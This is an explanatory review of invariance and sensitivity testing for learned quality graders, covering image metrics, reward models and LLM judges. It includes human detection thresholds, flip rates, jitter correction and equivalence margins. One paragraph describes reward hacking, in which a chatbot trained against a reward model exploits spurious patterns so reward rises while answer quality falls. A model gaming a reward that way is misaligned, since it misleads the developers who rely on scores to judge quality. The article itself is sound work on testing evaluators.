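# Imperceptible input changes and learned quality graders: invariance tests for image metrics, reward models and LLM judges

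## What quality graders are and which changes they should ignore

A quality grader is a model that outputs a score, a preference or a verdict on an image or a text in place of a human rater. Engineers use graders to compare image compression methods, rank chatbots and train new systems, mostly because asking people is slow and expensive. A grader is a fair substitute for people only if its output changes when human opinion changes and not otherwise. Many graders do badly on the second condition, because some edits that don't change people's ratings still change the grader's score.

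Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed viewers a reference image and two distorted copies of it, and asked which copy was more similar to the reference. They then shifted both copies by one pixel, left the reference unchanged, and asked again. No viewer changed their answer, but two widely used image metrics, MS-SSIM and LPIPS, reversed their ranking of the copies after the shift.

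### Four kinds of grader

MS-SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference metrics, which compare an undistorted original image with a copy and output a number for how different they are. Some full-reference metrics are hand-written formulas. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local structure in the two images, and MS-SSIM repeats the comparison at several scales. LPIPS is a learned metric. It passes both images through a neural network, typically one trained to recognise objects, and adds up the weighted differences between the network's internal activations. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, fitted the weights to part of a collection of 484,000 human judgements. For each judgement, a person looked at a small image patch and two distorted versions and picked the closer one. DISTS, a later full-reference metric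 that Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Image Quality Assessment*, has its weights fitted instead to quality ratings for 81 photographs, each distorted in 25 ways at five strengths.

A no-reference metric scores the quality of a single image, so it suits the common case where no original exists, such as a photograph straight from a phone. The human data for these metrics are ratings of individual images. Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) built *KonIQ-10k*, a dataset that many of these metrics learn from, by having 1,459 online workers rate 10,073 photographs, with about 120 ratings per photograph. They estimated that their own metric, trained on this data, predicted the average opinion about as well as a panel of nine raters would.

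A reward model is a text grader that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number for how good the response is. Developers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions. They then train it either on responses with human scores or on pairs of responses labelled with the one people preferred (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025, *reWordBench*). Developers use reward models both as evaluators and to train chatbots, which makes the models' errors more consequential.

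An LLM judge is a language model that receives an item to review and written instructions, called the rubric. It returns a verdict in words or digits, such as yes or no on whether an answer breaks a safety policy, or a mark from 1 to 6 on a school essay. Often nobody has fitted the judge to human ratings for the task. It relies instead on the rubric and its general training, and developers later compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the RAND Corporation, regard such comparisons as limited assurance. Agreement on a small validation set is weak evidence of how the judge will behave when the layout, wording or length of the item varies.

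These kinds of grader overlap. For example, DeQA-Score (You, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*) is a language model with an image encoder that functions as a no-reference metric.

### Ratings, preferences and tokens

The mean opinion score is the average of the ratings that a group of people give to one image, or (u₁ + … + u_N)/N for N observers who give scores u₁ to u_N. The telecommunications standards body ITU (2023), whose Recommendation BT.500 governs much of this testing, asks for at least 15 observers and a 95% confidence interval around each mean. If individual ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, the interval for 15 observers extends about half a point either side of the mean. *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (Zhou, Amirpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a differential version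 for images with an original. It averages the difference between each person's rating of the original and of the distorted copy, which reduces the influence of the picture's content.

Scores from different experiments do not share a scale. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets*, had 40 people re-rate 919 images from 23 datasets under one protocol, then used the new ratings to align the datasets' original scales. LIQE, a no-reference metric, had ranked images well within each of two datasets, but it scored images from one consistently lower than images from the other that were equally good on the common scale.

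In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two items instead of scoring each on a scale. *DISRQAD* (2026), a dataset of digitally enlarged images, uses pairs partly because non-experts find choosing easier than putting a number on quality. To turn choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a hidden score r and A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A wins about 73% of the time if its score is one unit higher than B's, and about 88% if it is two units higher. Training a reward model on pairs means adjusting it so that its scores make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

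The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding ten to every reward for a given prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing until it is compared with another. If an edit lowers the rewards of two competing responses by the same amount, the reward model has failed an invariance test, but the preference between them stays the same, and for many purposes the failure does no harm.

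Language-based graders read and write tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, word fragments, single characters or bytes. Software splits the input text into tokens, and two strings that look the same on a screen can split differently. Answering in tokens also divides a continuous quality scale into steps. You et al. illustrate this with an earlier method that trains a model to answer "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". Two images with mean opinion scores of 3.38 and 3.49 get the labels "fair" and "good", because the border is at 3.4. DeQA-Score reduces this problem by using the probabilities that the model assigns to all five words. With 30% on "fair" (3 points) and 70% on "good" (4 points), the score is 3.7. If a grader reports only its most probable word, a trivial edit can change the result by a full grade when the input is near a border, while even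 a substantial edit may not change it when the input is far from one.

### Undetectable, quality-preserving, meaning-preserving

People use "harmless" for several things when they talk about edits, and it's worth keeping them apart because each calls for different evidence.

An undetectable change is one that people cannot reliably notice under stated conditions, such as a given viewing distance. ITU defines the design viewing distance of a screen as the distance at which neighbouring pixels lie one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart at the viewer's eye. For a 1920 × 1080 picture, that is 3.2 times the picture's height. A one-pixel shift therefore moves the image by one arcminute for a viewer at this distance and by about two for a viewer at half the distance. When Ghildyal and Liu warned participants that some side-by-side pairs might contain a shift, the participants called 81% of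 the one-pixel pairs identical, against 93% of the pairs with no shift. A few people seem to have noticed something even with a one-pixel shift, although nobody's preference changed in the similarity comparison.

Text has clearer cases of imperceptible change. The Cyrillic alphabet has a letter that looks the same as the Latin "e" in ordinary type. Swapping the two changes nothing a reader can see, but the computer stores a different character and a language model may receive different tokens.

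Other changes are noticeable but don't affect quality. Ding and colleagues compare a photograph of grass with a heavily compressed version and with a second sample of the same grass, in which every blade is in a different place. Anyone who looks closely can tell the second sample from the original, but people rate it above the compressed version. SSIM, LPIPS and six other metrics rank the compressed version higher. Evidence that a change preserves quality has to come from ratings or preferences, because a test of whether people can spot the difference would give the wrong answer here.

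The term "quality-preserving" also describes an average across raters. Yang and colleagues found that part of the disagreement among their raters followed personal tastes for particular image features, though the effect was modest. An edit could therefore please some viewers, annoy others and leave the mean opinion score unchanged.

A meaning-preserving change alters a text's form but not its meaning. For example, Wu and colleagues reword "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". Texts with the same meaning often have the same quality, but not always. Shortening every variable name in a computer program to a single letter keeps the program's function but makes it harder to read, so a grader that lowers its score is arguably right. Wu and colleagues raise the same problem about wrapping an answer in quotation marks. They therefore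 apply the edit to both the better and the worse response and check that the grader still ranks them in the same order.

Answers that differ in meaning can also be equally good. For example, "dolphin and shark" and "whale and tuna" answer the ocean question equally well.

Whether a grader should ignore typos depends on what raters are asked to judge. Any attentive reader can see the typo in "Dolphin anw shark", but it probably shouldn't lower the score if raters are judging whether the answer is correct. It may well matter in an essay that teachers mark for the quality of its writing. A score drop after typos therefore shows that the grader is sensitive to spelling, but a study needs human ratings of the same misspelt texts, under the same instructions, to show that this is a fault. It is much easier to argue that a grader should ignore a look-alike letter, because no reader could have a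 reason to mark it down.

### Invariance, sensitivity and the constant grader

G(x) is the grader's output on an input x, and δ(x) is the input after some change δ. The grader is invariant under δ, within a margin ε, if |G(δ(x)) − G(x)| ≤ ε across the inputs of interest. For a grader that picks between two options, invariance means that the pick stays the same. The precision of the human data is a sensible lower limit for ε. If an experiment measures each mean opinion score only to within half a point, it cannot show that human opinion changed by less than a tenth of a point, so it gives no grounds for requiring the same of a grader.

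A grader should also be sensitive, meaning that where people see a real difference in quality, its output should differ in the same direction. Testing invariance alone is not enough, because a useless grader can pass. A grader that returns 3 for every input satisfies the definition above with ε = 0 for every possible change. A grader that only counts characters is perfectly invariant to look-alike letters and to typos that replace one letter with another, but also to replacing a true statement with a false one of the same length.

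Ding and colleagues trained DISTS to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the gap between the metric's output and the human rating, and the second is the distance the metric assigns to two patches from the same texture. The texture term alone could be minimised by outputting zero for every pair of images, but the rating term rules that out. The tolerance also has to depend on content, since the metric should accept moved blades of grass in a lawn but not moved features in a face. DISTS handles this by combining a comparison of average texture statistics with a comparison of structure.

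Dev and colleagues include both kinds of test in their suite for LLM judges. Consistency tests reformat, paraphrase, lengthen or shorten a response, which should not change its score. Discriminative tests rewrite the response so that it clearly violates the rubric, which should reverse the verdict. They ran a related pair of tests on records of AI agents at work, editing 16 records to introduce violations and 16 to make them comply with the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 15 of the 16 compliant records but only 11 of the 16 with violations, while the other three judges each got 14 of the records with violations right. Sixteen records are too few to rank the judges, but the setup shows why both tests are needed, since a judge that always answered "compliant" would have scored 16 out of 16 on one and zero on the other. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), which adds noise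 to numerical tables and tracks how the judge responds, likewise treats a failure to respond to dramatic changes in the input as a sign that the judge is untrustworthy.

### What failures do to rankings and to training

Averaging over enough items would remove most of the damage from failures of invariance if they were random and affected every system equally. It doesn't help when a harmless change recurs in one system's outputs. Ghildyal and Liu point to earlier work that found LPIPS unreliable on pictures from one family of image-restoration methods, and that attributed this to small misalignments between the restored pictures and the originals. Such a method can rank lower because of an offset that viewers wouldn't mind, and a larger test set won't fix that, because the same offset is in every picture. A reward model that responds to a formatting quirk would similarly bias the ranking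 of a chatbot that has that quirk.

Spurious patterns in a reward model do more harm when developers use the model to train a chatbot. Training favours whatever raises the reward, and Wu and colleagues warn that a spurious pattern can then push the reward up while the quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Ding and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images. They started from pure noise and altered it step by step to bring it closer to a reference photograph, as measured by a single metric in each run. Every run greatly lowered the distortion score. Optimizing with DISTS recovered the photograph, and LPIPS recovered most of it with some visible blemishes, but GMSD and GTI-CNN did not recover it. GTI-CNN's designers had deliberately made it tolerant of small geometric changes, which, according to Ding and colleagues, discarded much of the structure that people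 look at.

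## How an invariance test is built and scored

An invariance test checks whether a grader's outputs agree before and after a change to the input that shouldn't affect them. The tester doesn't need to know the correct score for either version of the input.

The approach comes from software engineering. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) described a way to test programs whose answers are hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. If every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the correct distance. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to language models in a testing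 method called CheckList. One of its invariance tests replaces place names in tweets to airlines and checks that a sentiment classifier's output stays the same. Google's commercial classifier failed on 20.8% of cases and Microsoft's on 7%.

An invariance test assumes that people's ratings stay the same after a change such as a one-pixel shift or a reworded answer. Unlike the symmetry of distances, which is a mathematical fact, this assumption is empirical, so the tester first has to show that the change doesn't affect people's ratings. The tester then applies it, measures how much the grader's score changes, subtracts any variation the grader shows on unchanged inputs, and compares the remainder with a margin set beforehand.

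### Detection thresholds and the observer's criterion

One way to show that a change is harmless is to show that people can't detect it. In a two-way forced choice, an observer sees two images and has to pick the one that was altered. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time by guessing. Repeating the trial with changes of many sizes gives the psychometric function, which is the percentage of correct answers plotted against the size of the change. It rises from 50% towards 100%, and researchers often take the detection threshold to be the point where it crosses 75%. That threshold is a convention, and observers who pick correctly 70% of the time are below it but still see something.

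Another option is to show people two images and ask whether they are the same or different. Ghildyal and Liu did this in the shift experiment described earlier. They cropped patches from 50 photographs, paired each patch with copies shifted by zero to nine pixels, and collected 150 answers for each size of shift from 30 people. The share of "same" answers was 81% at one pixel, 56% at two, 27% at five and 10% at nine.

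The difficulty with this format is that people differ in how much evidence they need before they answer "different". Signal detection theory separates this criterion from sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell the altered case from the unaltered one. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

In a same-or-different experiment, the hit rate is the share of "different" answers when there is a change, and the false-alarm rate is the share when there is none. Sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, plot three observers with identical sensitivity and false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. By this formula, when d′ = 1, the observers would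 report seeing the change 17%, 39% and 77% of the time. An experimenter who set the threshold at 50% "yes" answers would conclude that the change was invisible to the first two and visible to the third.

In Ghildyal and Liu's data, people answered "different" to 10 of the 150 identical pairs, a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. Putting their counts into the formula gives a d′ of about 0.6 for a one-pixel shift and 1.35 for two pixels, so d′ reaches 1 at roughly one and a half pixels. The raw share of "different" answers passes 50% only between two and three pixels, so the choice of rule moves the threshold by most of a pixel. These figures are rough, because they pool 30 people with different criteria and because the formula wasn't designed for quite this kind of comparison between two images.

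Instructions also affect which changes people notice. In a pilot, Ghildyal and Liu asked whether two images looked the same, and many participants didn't know whether the question was about the objects in the pictures or about flaws in one of them. People also tended to overlook differences. The warning in the main experiment dealt with this, but it probably made participants more sensitive than ordinary viewers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, thought that reliable thresholds would require excessive instructions, especially for pictures that were already blurred or compressed. So they instead asked whether the altered and original images looked identical, and counted a change as undetectable if people failed to tell the images apart 75% of the time.

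That rule does not correct for false alarms. Cautious observers with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% could answer "identical" 75% of the time when shown a change with a d′ of about 1.3. In a two-way forced choice, the same observers would pick out the altered image about 82% of the time, because the expected share of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. So a change can pass the identical-or-not rule and still be well above the usual forced-choice threshold.

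Forced choice mostly avoids the problem, because the observer has to pick one image however cautious they are. But it needs more trials to be as precise. Lesmes and colleagues cite findings that, for the same number of trials, thresholds from yes-no questions vary only 25–50% as much as those from forced choice. A yes-no experiment can keep much of that efficiency and still correct for the criterion if it includes enough unaltered pairs to estimate the false-alarm rate.

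If people can't detect a change, they have no basis for rating the two versions differently on any task. But the results of a detection experiment apply only to the viewing conditions it used, and an average over observers can hide a few who do detect the change. Requiring that changes be undetectable also excludes those that people notice but don't mind, such as the rearranged blades of grass in the texture example.

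### When people can see the change

Readers notice most edits to text, so detection experiments are of little use for paraphrases. New human ratings of both versions would be the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, so researchers often ask annotators to confirm that the two versions are equivalent.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did this for reworded safety policies. They accepted a rewrite only if three annotators agreed that it preserved six properties, including the policy's exceptions and how strongly it forbade something. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites passed. Inattentive annotators could also produce a high pass rate, so it helps to mix in rewrites that ought to fail. The paper included a second group of rewrites meant to alter at least one property, and annotators passed 30% of them as fully equivalent. Either the model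 that wrote these rewrites often failed to make the intended change, or the annotators often missed it. Only the second explanation would weaken the certification of the other rewrites.

Annotators can also correctly judge that an edit preserves meaning but miss that it changes quality, as when a program's variable names are shortened to single letters. Their certification is most convincing when the grader should consider only meaning, as with a policy that should produce the same verdict however it is worded.

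The method that takes the least work is to measure similarity automatically. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how alike they are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. For some of its noisier edits, such as deleting a random word, reWordBench requires a cosine of at least 0.7. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these edits aren't guaranteed to preserve meaning. Deleting "not" from a long answer can reverse its main claim, but the two versions may still score as very similar because nearly all the text is the same. The filter can also reject a good paraphrase because the paraphrase shares few words with the original.

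Image metrics have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that two images at the same metric distance from an original can differ drastically in quality, so they screened their altered images with human viewers. The safe limit on distance also varies from image to image. Using one learned model to certify the inputs for testing another is also somewhat circular, since both may miss the same changes. Automatic similarity measures seem best suited to discarding obvious failures before people look at the rest.

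### Applying the change and measuring the response

The altered and unaltered inputs should differ only in the change under test. Even a one-pixel shift can introduce another difference, because moving a picture sideways leaves an empty strip at its edge. Ghildyal and Liu cropped both the shifted and the unshifted images to the same slightly narrower size, so that neither the border nor the image size could explain a difference in score. For text, Wu and colleagues calculate results only on the items an edit applies to, since including the others would dilute its effect.

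The table lists four common measures of the grader's response to the change. The grader's scores for two competing items are s₁ and s₂ before the change and ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ after it.

| Measure | Formula | Needs human preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | G(δ(x)) − G(x), averaged over items | No |
| Rank-flip rate | Share of pairs for which (s₁ < s₂) ≠ (ŝ₁ < ŝ₂) | No |
| Drop in ranking accuracy | A − Â, where A and Â are the shares of pairs ranked as people ranked them, before and after the change | Yes |
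| Excess flip rate | P_flip − P_jitter | No |

The score difference uses the most information, but it is in the grader's own units. A fall of 0.1 may be large for one grader and trivial for another, so comparing graders requires converting the differences to a common scale, ideally a human one. Rises and falls also cancel out in a simple average. Averaging the absolute differences avoids this but loses the direction of the changes.

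Ranking measures avoid the problem of units. They are also unaffected by a uniform fall in score, because subtracting the same amount from s₁ and s₂ leaves their order unchanged. Wu and colleagues rely on this for edits such as added quotation marks, which may make both answers slightly worse.

This tolerance can hide a real fault. Suppose an image metric adds the same penalty to every picture that is one pixel out of place. If the tester shifts both distorted copies, as Ghildyal and Liu did, the ranking never flips and the metric passes. It would still underrate the restoration methods described earlier, whose outputs are slightly misaligned. Shifting only one copy would expose the fault. A uniform drop in scores also matters when someone uses the score by itself, for example to discard every answer below a fixed threshold.

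Whether a change flips a ranking also depends on how close the items' scores are. A change that moves scores by 0.2 will flip many pairs in a test set full of near-ties and none in a set where the better item always leads by a full point. Flip rates from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

The drop in ranking accuracy can also hide flips, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and an edit reverses ten of the correct rankings and ten of the wrong ones. Accuracy stays at 80%, so the drop is zero, even though the edit reversed 20% of the preferences. The flip rate is always at least as large as the drop. However, the drop shows whether the edit made the grader worse at predicting human choices, which the flip rate alone cannot show.

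### Subtracting jitter

Metrics such as SSIM return the same number each time they process the same image, but LLM judges often give different verdicts on the same input. This happens even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model choose its most probable token every time. Some verdicts will therefore flip after a rewrite for reasons unrelated to the rewrite.

Weng and colleagues estimate this jitter by running each judge three times on an identical input and counting how many of the three pairs of verdicts disagree. They subtract the average disagreement rate from the flip rate after a rewrite, which can change which judge looks more stable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini flipped about 7.9% of its verdicts after equivalent rewrites, against about 4.3% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4-mini's jitter was 6.8% and Claude Haiku's was 0.7%, so their excess flip rates were 1.1 and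 3.6 percentage points.

The flip rate and the jitter rate have to compare the same kinds of run. If a judge answers "unsafe" to an item 90% of the time, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a single run will disagree with the majority of three other runs only about 12% of the time, because a majority is steadier. Weng and colleagues use the majority of three reruns as each item's reference verdict, but their proof that the correction is unbiased assumes a comparison between single runs. If they counted flips against the majority, subtracting the full jitter rate would remove slightly too much, which could contribute to the small negative excesses they report for some judges.

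Testers also need to decide beforehand how to handle unusable outputs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash often failed to return a readable verdict in this experiment. Excluding those cases gave it an excess flip rate of 7.6%, while counting every unreadable reply to a rewrite as a flip gave it 26.6%.

### Margins, equivalence and sample size

Consider an invented example. A judge grades 200 items. Its jitter is 6%, and after a harmless rewrite it flips 10% of its verdicts, so the excess is 4 percentage points. If the two rates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

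√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 points, which gives a rough 95% interval from −1.3 to 9.3 points. The interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that the rewrite has any effect. It would be a mistake to call the judge invariant on that basis, because an excess of 9 points is also compatible with the data. If the tester had set a margin of 5 points, this experiment would show neither a failure nor invariance within the margin.

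A conventional significance test tests only for a difference. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, a non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one. Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that a meaningful effect exists and requires evidence against it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. The researcher sets a lower and an upper bound around zero, based on the smallest effect that would matter, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out effects beyond either bound. For an excess flip rate, the upper bound is the important one. In the invented example, the one-sided upper confidence limit at the 5% level is about 8.5 points, which exceeds the margin of 5, so the data do not establish equivalence.

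No statistical procedure can choose the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a useful precedent from medicine. On a 100 mm scale for back pain, researchers treat 9 mm as the smallest important difference because that is where patients begin to say "slightly better" instead of "equal". A margin for an image grader could similarly come from the smallest change in quality that viewers reliably report. For a judge that ranks chatbots, the margin should probably also depend on how far apart the chatbots' scores are, since a 5-point margin is of little use if the top two are 2 points apart. The margin has to be set before the results are known, because otherwise it is too easy to pick one that the grader meets.

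Weng and colleagues set their margin at 5 points in advance. In their test of GPT-5.4-mini on 500 items, replacing words in the policy with synonyms gave a 95% interval for the excess of −2.8 to 1.7 points, which is evidence of invariance within the margin. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front gave an interval of −0.3 to 5.7 points, which is inconclusive because it extends past the margin. A significance test would have found no significant effect in either case.

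Showing invariance can take far more data than people expect. Suppose the invented judge still has 6% jitter, the two rates are independent, and the tester wants an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point excess. The tester needs about 280 items if the true excess is zero, about 890 if it is 2 points, and about 9,000 if it is 4 points, because the test must then distinguish 4 from 5. Weng and colleagues give a formula for the opposite task, detecting an excess that exists. It gives 185 items for a 5-point excess over 5% jitter and 477 for a 3-point excess, but it treats the jitter rate as known, while in practice the tester has to estimate it.

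The independence assumption is usually wrong, since both rates come from the same items. An item near the border between two verdicts is likely to flip with or without a rewrite, and this overlap generally makes the true interval narrower than the rough one. Weng and colleagues account for the overlap by subtracting jitter item by item and then resampling. They draw a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the excess, repeating this 10,000 times to see how much it varies. Each draw keeps all the results for an item together, because treating five rewrites of one item as five independent items would make the interval too narrow.

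### Adding a change that should move the score

A grader that gives every input the same score passes every test described so far, so a complete design also includes a change that should affect the score. CheckList calls this a directional test. Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets to airlines and counted a failure if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. Google's classifier failed in 34.6% of cases. Like the invariance test, the directional test doesn't need a human label for the original tweet, because the tester only needs to know which way the score should move.

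The CheckList version requires only that the score not rise, so a classifier that gives every tweet the same score would pass. CheckList catches such a classifier with a separate set of simple examples that have known answers. A paired design without those examples has to require the output to move in the right direction. Weng and colleagues do this by switching judges from a strict policy to a lenient one that covers the same risks. Verdicts should then change often, and nearly always from "unsafe" to "safe".

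Changes that should affect the grade need checking as carefully as changes that shouldn't. Dev and colleagues had a language model insert the violations into their 16 agent records, but had to correct 14 of them by hand. They attribute this mainly to the model's safety restrictions, which interfered with writing violations. Without these corrections, a judge that rightly saw no violation would have failed the sensitivity test.

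## Comparing a metric's threshold with the human threshold: rotation, translation, scale and colour

Full-reference metrics have no detection threshold like the one people have. Nobody can see that a photograph has been rotated by a tenth of a degree, but a metric that compares it with the original still returns a distance above zero. The same is true of nearly any change, so a test that required a distance of exactly zero would fail every useful metric. A tester needs to know how large the distance can get, in each metric's own units, before it corresponds to a change people can see.

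Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, proposed a way to find that distance for any metric and convert it into physical units, such as degrees of rotation, so that testers can compare it directly with the human threshold. They applied the method to rotation, translation (moving the picture up, down or sideways), scaling and changes in the colour of the light. These changes happen all the time outside the laboratory, as viewers and objects move and the light shifts. Because they don't alter the structure of a scene, the researchers expected people to be fairly tolerant of them and thought metrics should be too.

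### From a distance to degrees of rotation

The method first measures how the metric responds as a change grows. For rotation, the researchers turned images in steps of 0.1 degrees, up to 10 degrees, and averaged the metric's distance from the original at each step. This gives a curve d(θ), where θ is the angle and d is the average distance in the metric's own units.

Next they converted d to a human scale. They used TID2013, a public database of 25 pictures, each with 24 types of distortion at five strengths. The distortions include noise, compression faults and changes in contrast and colour, and every distorted copy has a human rating. The researchers rescaled the ratings to a number D, which runs from 0 for an invisible distortion to 1 for the worst in the database. They then computed each metric's distances for the same pictures and fitted the curve

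D = a·d^b,

with separate values of a and b for each metric. The exponent b lets the curve bend, since the ratings rise quickly for mild distortions and level off for severe ones.

Five observers took a forced-choice test with TID2013 images to find the human threshold on this scale. Each observer saw 20 values of D 15 times each, for a total of 1,500 choices. The psychometric function crossed 75% correct at D = 0.44 ± 0.05. The metric's threshold is the angle at which its converted response reaches D = 0.44.

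Suppose an invented metric has a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and its distance grows by 0.08 per degree of rotation. Then D = 0.9 × √(0.08θ), and setting D to 0.44 gives

θ = (0.44/0.9)² / 0.08 ≈ 3.0 degrees.

For the invented metric, the ends of the human range, 0.39 and 0.49, correspond to rotations of 2.3 and 3.7 degrees. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues count a metric as human-like if the human threshold for the same change falls between these two converted values. The human threshold for rotation is 3.6 degrees, so the metric just passes.

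Judging rotation on a scale fitted to noise and compression is reasonable because the method tests whether a metric measures how different two images look to people. Such a metric would give a barely visible rotation about the same distance as barely visible noise. The fit itself is a bigger concern, since a two-parameter curve can be too high or too low near the threshold, and the ± 0.05 covers only the uncertainty in the human figure.

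The study also used only five observers, and their detection threshold of 0.44 is surprisingly high for a scale that is supposed to start at "invisible". More sensitive observers would have given a lower value, which would also lower every metric's threshold and make the metrics look more sensitive to rotation, scaling and translation than the study reports.

### What people can see

The researchers also measured human thresholds for the changes themselves, using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition research. People detected a rotation at 3.6 ± 1.5 degrees and an enlargement at a scale factor of 1.03 ± 0.02, or about 3%. Older experiments on synthetic patterns gave similar figures of 3 degrees and 1.03.

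The threshold for translation was 0.23 ± 0.10 degrees of visual angle, where one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The classical threshold is about ten times smaller, at 0.024 degrees. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute the difference to the older experiment's conditions, which let people judge position unusually finely. A more recent experiment with small striped patches gave 0.12 degrees.

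The figure of 0.23 degrees may well be too high. It equals about 14 pixels at the ITU's design viewing distance, whereas participants in Ghildyal and Liu's shift experiment reached a d′ of 1, or about 76% correct in a forced choice, at roughly one and a half pixels. The two results would agree only if those participants sat about nine times closer than the design distance.

The task may explain part of the difference. A tilted horizon shows which of two photographs was rotated, but a photograph shifted slightly sideways looks as natural as the original. After a shift, an observer could clearly see that the two pictures differed and still have to guess which one was altered.

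The colour threshold has to cover every direction a tint can take. Yoonessi and Kingdom (2008) suggested that people might be relatively insensitive to a uniform tint over a whole scene, because vision has to discount changes in lighting. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues used the CIE xy diagram, a standard map of hue and saturation that leaves out brightness. Starting at white, they measured how far the light could change in four directions before people noticed, then fitted an ellipse to the results. The ellipse is longer in the yellow–blue direction than in the red–green direction, so yellow or blue tints can be larger before people notice them. Its size agrees well with an earlier experiment on synthetic textures.

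### The thresholds of six metrics

The study tested six metrics. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, compares two images pixel by pixel and serves as a baseline. SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS were described earlier. PerceptNet is a small network whose layers imitate the early stages of human vision. PIM is a network trained on video frames taken moments apart, which should make it tolerant of small movements.

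The images came from ImageNet, TID2013 and two sets of very small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour images). The table gives rotation thresholds for all four sets and translation thresholds for ImageNet, all in degrees. The figures are from the 2024 version of the study, which was revised in September 2025.

| | Rotation, MNIST | Rotation, CIFAR-10 | Rotation, TID2013 | Rotation, ImageNet | Translation, ImageNet |
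|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 2 ± 1 | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.19 ± 0.09 | 0.036 ± 0.010 |
| SSIM | 2.9 ± 1.5 | 1.5 ± 0.7 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.033 ± 0.004 |
| LPIPS | 3.7 ± 2 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.11 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| DISTS | 1.2 ± 0.8 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.13 ± 0.15 |
| PerceptNet | 4.0 ± 1.7 | 3.6 ± 1.8 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.036 ± 0.010 |
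| PIM | 10.7 ± 8.1 | 1.7 ± 0.9 | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 0.15 ± 0.13 |
| People | – | – | – | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |

The clearest result is for rotation of full-size photographs. On ImageNet, the human threshold is 16 to 33 times the metrics' thresholds. Even PIM's range, the widest of the metrics', ends at 0.7 degrees, while the human range starts at 2.1 degrees.

An error in the human threshold on the D scale is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If LPIPS had the same exponent as the invented metric and its response were proportional to the angle, D would have to be about 2.2 to move the LPIPS threshold from 0.15 to 3.6 degrees, but the scale ends at 1.

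On the small images the thresholds are much higher, and several include the human value. This is only weak evidence that the metrics behave like people on such images, because the human threshold comes from photographs, not digits or tiny pictures. Image size may explain most of the difference. The corner of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image is about 23 pixels from the centre, while the corner of a 512 × 384 TID2013 picture is 320 pixels away. LPIPS's rotation threshold is 1.4 degrees on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 degrees on TID2013, and both rotations move the corner by a little over half a pixel.

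So LPIPS seems to respond to how many pixels the content moves, whatever the angle. The other metrics fit this pattern less closely, and PerceptNet fits it badly, but all six have far lower thresholds on the larger pictures. Saving a photograph at twice the resolution would roughly halve such a metric's rotation threshold, but a viewer who saw it at the same size on the screen would notice no difference.

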